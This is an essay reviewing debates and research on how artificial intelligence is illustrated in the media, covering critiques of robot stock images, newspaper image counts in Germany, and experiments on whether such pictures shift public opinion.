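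Some of the people most worried about an AI catastrophe also dislike the robot pictures. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complains about articles on the dangers of AI that are illustrated with an evil-looking, armed robot. He worries about a highly capable system whose goals conflict with people's, and such a system would need an internet connection but no body. The short film *Slaughterbots*, which his institute released that year with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, shows swarms of tiny drones rather than androids.

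Tegmark, Dihal and Duarte all want to get rid of the robot pictures, but for nearly opposite reasons. Dihal and Duarte think the pictures make people afraid of a takeover they needn't fear, while Tegmark thinks a takeover is worth fearing and the pictures make people look for it in the wrong place.

James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, stands by the comparison with his film. He told CTV News in 2023 that he had warned people in 1984 and they hadn't listened. He was mainly worried about an arms race in military AI, ending in battles that computers fight too quickly for people to intervene. His argument defends the film's story, but someone could accept it and still object to the red-eyed skull, because the image shows a single robot and leaves out both the arms race and the loss of human control.

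The guide offers little help to an editor choosing an image for a serious article about catastrophic risk. Its list of missing images doesn't include pictures of dangers that people expect but that haven't happened yet. Its honesty principle warns against "extrapolating into an unlikely future", but the article may be about how likely that future is.

### Is accuracy the right test?

So far the argument has mostly been about whether the pictures match the technology. Dihal and Duarte cite the philosopher Alberto Romele's *Images of Artificial Intelligence* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2022) only on the colour blue, but its main argument challenges their whole approach. Romele agrees that the usual stock images are inaccurate, but thinks this is too obvious to be the real problem. He objects that the images shut down disagreement. In his view, they separate experts from everyone else, and people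 who see enough of them become numb to the urgent issues and resigned to AI.

More accurate pictures wouldn't necessarily help. Romele argues that a diagram of a neural network leaves out AI's place in society, and that a photo of a drone hides the AI inside another machine. He doesn't expect pictures of people's hopes and fears about AI to go away, because they meet a need that such diagrams and photos can't.

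His best example comes from searching the stock-image seller Getty Images in December 2020. The top result for facial recognition and AI showed a businessman using face recognition outdoors. Nothing in the picture was alarming, although critics of AI were arguing fiercely about the technology. A search for war and AI returned two robots and a drone in what looked like the aftermath of an apocalypse.

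The picture of the businessman would do well on the guide's four tests. It shows something the technology can really do, with a person using it, and would suit an article about facial recognition better than any picture of an android. But it would make the subject seem uncontroversial if it ran above an article about police surveillance.

Romele prefers what the French philosopher Jacques Rancière calls "pensive" images, which make people think without pushing them towards one conclusion. His example is Fabien Zocco's sculpture *Black Box*, in which black cubes move slowly across the floor as if alive, with no sign of how they work. The sculpture would fail a strict honesty test, because it doesn't show AI systems as they really are.

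Romele offers no evidence from viewers, which weakens his argument. He collected more than a hundred images through an Instagram account but discusses only a few.

Even so, Romele's standard suits the library better than the guide's does. Clarote's giant hands work better as a way to start an argument than as an accurate picture of AI. But some of these pictures also push viewers towards one conclusion. The sociologist Deborah Lupton (2026), inspired by Better Images of AI, made a booklet of collages about the "exploitative and extractive ethos" of big AI companies. Romele complains about images that inspire only hope, fear or trust, and an image that inspires only blame has the same fault.

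If the project accepted his argument, it would need a fifth test of whether a picture leaves room for the disagreement the article covers. The businessman would fail this test above an article on police surveillance, and *Power/Profit* might well fail it above one on whether AI companies do more good than harm.

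## How common are these images, and do they change what people think?

Critics usually show that robots and blue brains dominate pictures of AI by searching Google Images. Better Images of AI's guide reproduces a page of results from January 2023. In *Images of AI*, Vrabič Dežman (2025) describes a search for "artificial intelligence" made two years later from Amsterdam, using an anonymised browser. The results again featured brains, white humanoid robots and a lot of blue, although ChatGPT had been out for more than two years.

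These searches show that the pictures exist and that Google ranks them highly, but not how often people see them, because few people learn about AI through image searches. Researchers who count the pictures in published articles get rather different results.

### Robots in the newspapers

The most detailed count is *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025), which covers 818 images from 589 articles in six national German newspapers and magazines, including *Der Spiegel* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. It compares 2019 with the year from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Three trained coders recorded the objects in each picture, so a photo of a woman beside a robot counted under both humans and robots.

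Humans made up 44% of the objects in 2019 and 45% in the later period. Robots fell from 16% to 7%, and computers rose from 9% to 13%. Most of the humans were the people the articles were about, so these figures are weaker evidence against the critique than they appear. A portrait of a company founder doesn't show how an editor would illustrate AI without a founder to photograph.

It is fairer to compare robots with other attempts to show AI itself. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues put all such direct depictions at 37% in 2019 and 23% later. They don't say what these are percentages of, but the figures come right after those for objects, so the base is most likely objects. Robots would then make up about 43% of direct depictions in 2019 and about 30% later. If the base is images instead, the shares would be roughly 63% and 44%. Either way, the robots' share fell by nearly a third and was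 below half in the later period.

| German newspapers and magazines | 2019 | Nov 2022 to Oct 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 150 | 668 |
| Objects in them | 219 | 1,009 |
| Robots, as a share of objects | 16% | 7% |
| Number of robots | about 35 | 67 |
| Robots per 100 images | about 23 | 10 |
| Robots, as a share of direct depictions (base: objects) | about 43% | about 30% |

The six publications printed nearly twice as many robots with their AI articles after ChatGPT as before. Robots still made up a smaller share of the pictures, because the total more than quadrupled. The proportion of robots that were humanoid, the kind the guide objects to, rose from 80% in 2019 to 97%.

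However, the German press rarely illustrates articles about chatbots with robots, a mismatch Mustaklem compares to putting a picture of a pear on an article about apples. Only 8% of the later articles on generative AI had a robot picture.

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues conclude that there was no striking mismatch between pictures and text. This is a little generous, because they consider robots largely suitable for articles on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Their reason is that engineers often use the method in robotics, but developers also use it to train chatbots and game-playing programs, which have no bodies. The coders also found that editors often used robots to symbolize AI in general when an article named no particular technology, though less often in the later period.

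The study has other limits. It covers respected national titles, partly because the researchers found few illustrated articles on AI in the tabloids. It ends in October 2023 and doesn't count AI-generated illustrations separately. Its main finding is about robots, which are only one part of the guide's list.

### Do other studies agree?

The best evidence that robots dominate news images comes from *The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used software to sort pictures from AItopics, a website that collects news about AI, into ten groups of similar-looking images. They then interpreted the groups as three broader themes, one of which was sensationalism. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues' summary, robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019.

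Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues complain that the paper by Zhai's team doesn't name all the news outlets or explain the automated sorting in detail, which makes the data's quality hard to judge. Still, the two results are compatible. Zhai's team covered the years up to 2019, when robots were also more common in the German papers, and its collection from across the web probably includes more outlets that can't afford photographers.

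An earlier comparison of the United States and China found a pattern closer to the German one. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, Kong's *Artificial intelligence in news photographs* (2019) found people in 72% of the AI images in *The New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*. The AI applications shown were typically humanoid robots. Kong urges journalists to highlight the role of humans, although most of these pictures already included people.

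News photos show plenty of people, which complicates the claim that the usual images hide the people behind AI. But they show only certain kinds of people. In the German pictures, the most common professions were scientists, managers, and artists or musicians, and data labellers were not among them.

Men also appear more often than women. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues put men at 50% of the people shown in 2019 and 62% later, which they consider too small a difference to call male dominance. In *The gendered lens of AI*, Chen, Zhai and Sun (2024) examined 28,199 AI-related images from news sites, social media and elsewhere on the web, and found that male faces prevailed and women were consistently under-represented. This supports the guide's complaint about the prevalence of men, though not necessarily of men in suits. Some of the imbalance may reflect who runs AI companies, which news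 photos ought to show accurately.

Robots may also be more common in articles about danger. Krause (2024) sees the familiar science-fiction tropes, including robots, androids and code, in recent coverage of AI's risks and dangers. *Robots and Code*, Krause's case study of German quality media from January to September 2024, covers only articles on that subject. This doesn't contradict the newspaper count, because most articles about AI are on other subjects, but it suggests that an average across all AI coverage could hide a heavier use of robots in the articles where critics worry about them most.

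Search results and newspapers differ partly because a search for "artificial intelligence" doesn't name an event, a company or a use, so Google returns pictures made to represent the whole subject. A newspaper article usually mentions a person or product that the picture desk can show instead. Print papers can also run an article without a picture, whereas many websites need one for every headline. The critique therefore probably describes stock libraries and generic web pages better than it describes serious newspapers.

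### Why the pictures persist

Vrabič Dežman attributes the persistence of stock images of AI more to "mindless inertia" than to anyone's intention. In his account, anonymous digital workers, mostly in the Global South, make the images to sell, and the images don't reflect the attitudes of their makers or the public. Editors choose them, sometimes just to attract attention. Search engines and stock sites then display the already familiar pictures more prominently, so more people find and reuse them.

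Mustaklem gave a simpler explanation when her Reuters Institute interviewer wondered whether journalists default to robots because they don't understand AI: "That's all that's available". She was exaggerating only slightly. In an early test for *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, the newsletter AI Snake Oil found humanoids or robots in 11 of the first 20 Shutterstock results for "artificial intelligence". The other nine had neither, though some of those may have been no better.

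The same test suggests that image generators could make things worse. AI Snake Oil tried four prompts about AI on Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, and made 20 pictures with each. For every prompt, more than 90% of the pictures contained humanoids. When "in healthcare" was added to the prompt, only one of the 20 pictures had anything to do with healthcare.

According to AI Snake Oil, the generator probably learned the habit from stock photos, since it sometimes reproduced their watermarks. If news sites publish generated pictures of robots and developers train new models on them, those models will be even more likely to produce robots. Vrabič Dežman warns of the same feedback loop. In January 2025 he asked ChatGPT for an image of "Artificial Intelligence" and got a metallic humanoid with a glowing, transparent brain, standing in front of circuits and blue and pink lights.

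One picture is weak evidence, and the Stable Diffusion test is now four years old. The loop is also fairly easy to break. AI Snake Oil recommends asking for a scene rather than a concept, such as a doctor looking at a scan on a computer. Just replacing "artificial intelligence" with "machine learning" got rid of the robots, although most of the pictures were unusable. A generator can therefore help an editor who knows what the article is about, but a prompt that says only "AI" will probably produce a cliché.

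Vrabič Dežman values the Better Images of AI library but doesn't think it can solve the problem by itself. He argues that the standard pictures will drown out good alternatives unless search engines, stock sites and news organisations change how they circulate images. He also wants the public to learn to question the images they see. He writes that better pictures, even if every outlet adopted them, wouldn't automatically improve AI or people's understanding of it.

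This is a reasonable challenge to the idea that bad pictures persist mostly because better ones are in short supply, but his account makes the system sound more rigid than the German figures suggest. Robots' share of the objects pictured more than halved in four years without any reform of search rankings. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues think journalists may have stopped imagining AI as a robot once they had used ChatGPT. Screenshots of ChatGPT were among the most common computer images in the later period, so a popular product may have done more than any campaign to reduce the use of robot images.

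### Do the pictures change opinions?

The guide's summary states that stock images "strongly influence" how non-experts think about and understand a subject. Vrabič Dežman also writes that the images shape how people think about AI, but says he didn't set out to measure their effect on the public. Later in the post, he writes that they "have left few fooled". Both statements could be true if the images influence people without deceiving them.

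In the most relevant experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Each person read a short definition of AI, then received one of four texts and one of four sets of images, both assigned at random.

One group read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, another read that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity, a third read both statements, and a fourth read neither. The images showed an Amazon Echo Dot with the Siri logo, two real personal robots, or the Terminator and Ultron (a murderous robot from the *Avengers* films) with the logo of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. One group saw no images.

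Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 4, reversing the score for the question about a ban. The images alone, including the Terminator, had no statistically significant effect on support.

The effect of a picture depended on the text beside it. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful text and saw the Echo and Siri. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the frightening text and saw the film robots. The interaction between image and text was statistically significant but small, explaining about 1% of the variation in support.

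The gap of about half a point overstates the pictures' effect. The two groups saw different images but also read different texts, so the pictures account for only part of the gap. These were also the highest and lowest of 16 groups, each with about 120 people. With answers this varied, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.3 between the top and bottom groups.

This does not prove that the pictures are harmless. Bingaman and colleagues note that other researchers have found images can shift opinion on scientific subjects, as pictures of solar panels did in messages about climate change. Their own participants saw a couple of images once, in a survey. The definition that everyone read also mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves", which may have already given them the idea that a robot picture would suggest.

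More importantly, the experiment measured support for AI but didn't test for false beliefs about it. Someone could come away believing that chatbots have bodies and still want the government to fund them.

Critics could also reply that the harm builds up over years of seeing the same robot images. This may be right, but testing a single exposure can neither rule it out nor support a claim of strong influence.

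### What have newer experiments found?

Several experiments from 2026 tested human-like pictures or designs, but none compared a picture of a robot with an ordinary photo above a news article. The closest is the last of six studies in *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026). In it, 178 Chinese participants each looked at a picture of a robot and imagined working with an AI teammate. Half saw a more human-like robot and half a less human-like one.

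The more human-like robots seemed more human to participants, scoring 64 out of 100 against 33 for the others, but were rated less competent, at 3.70 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.16. Participants' willingness to work with the AI didn't differ detectably.

This result is fairly weak evidence against the claim that human-like pictures make people overestimate AI. Every participant saw a robot, so the study can't show what happens when an editor replaces a robot with something else. It used only 12 pictures, which could have differed in how eerie or familiar they looked, and Yan no longer has records confirming exactly which image files participants saw.

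Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, ran two larger experiments in Germany. In the first, which used words rather than pictures, they gave 862 people a news article that described a medical chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. When the article stressed the risks of AI, the machine-like description raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The human-like description had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the article stressed progress, the machine-like description had no such advantage.

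In the second experiment, 868 people chatted with either "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm tone, or "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a concise style. The two groups trusted their chatbots about equally, but people who talked to Kai rated their personal connection with it about half a point higher. The chatbots also differed in name and manner, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the picture.

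Human-like design may matter more when people are deciding whether to rely on a system. In an experiment with 1,256 people using a financial advice system, Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, found that human-like designs indirectly made the system seem less risky by increasing trust in it. This is nearly the opposite of the fear that critics associate with robot pictures, and better fits their other worry, that people will trust a human-like machine too much. But using a friendly on-screen adviser is very different from seeing a menacing robot in a news illustration.

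These experiments mostly measure trust, competence and willingness to use AI, rather than what people think AI is. In a British survey that AI Snake Oil cites, most people couldn't give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter defined it as robots. The newsletter attributes this "no doubt in part" to the media, which is plausible, but the survey can't show where people got the idea. The survey also predates ChatGPT, which has since given many people a much more direct idea of what AI looks like.
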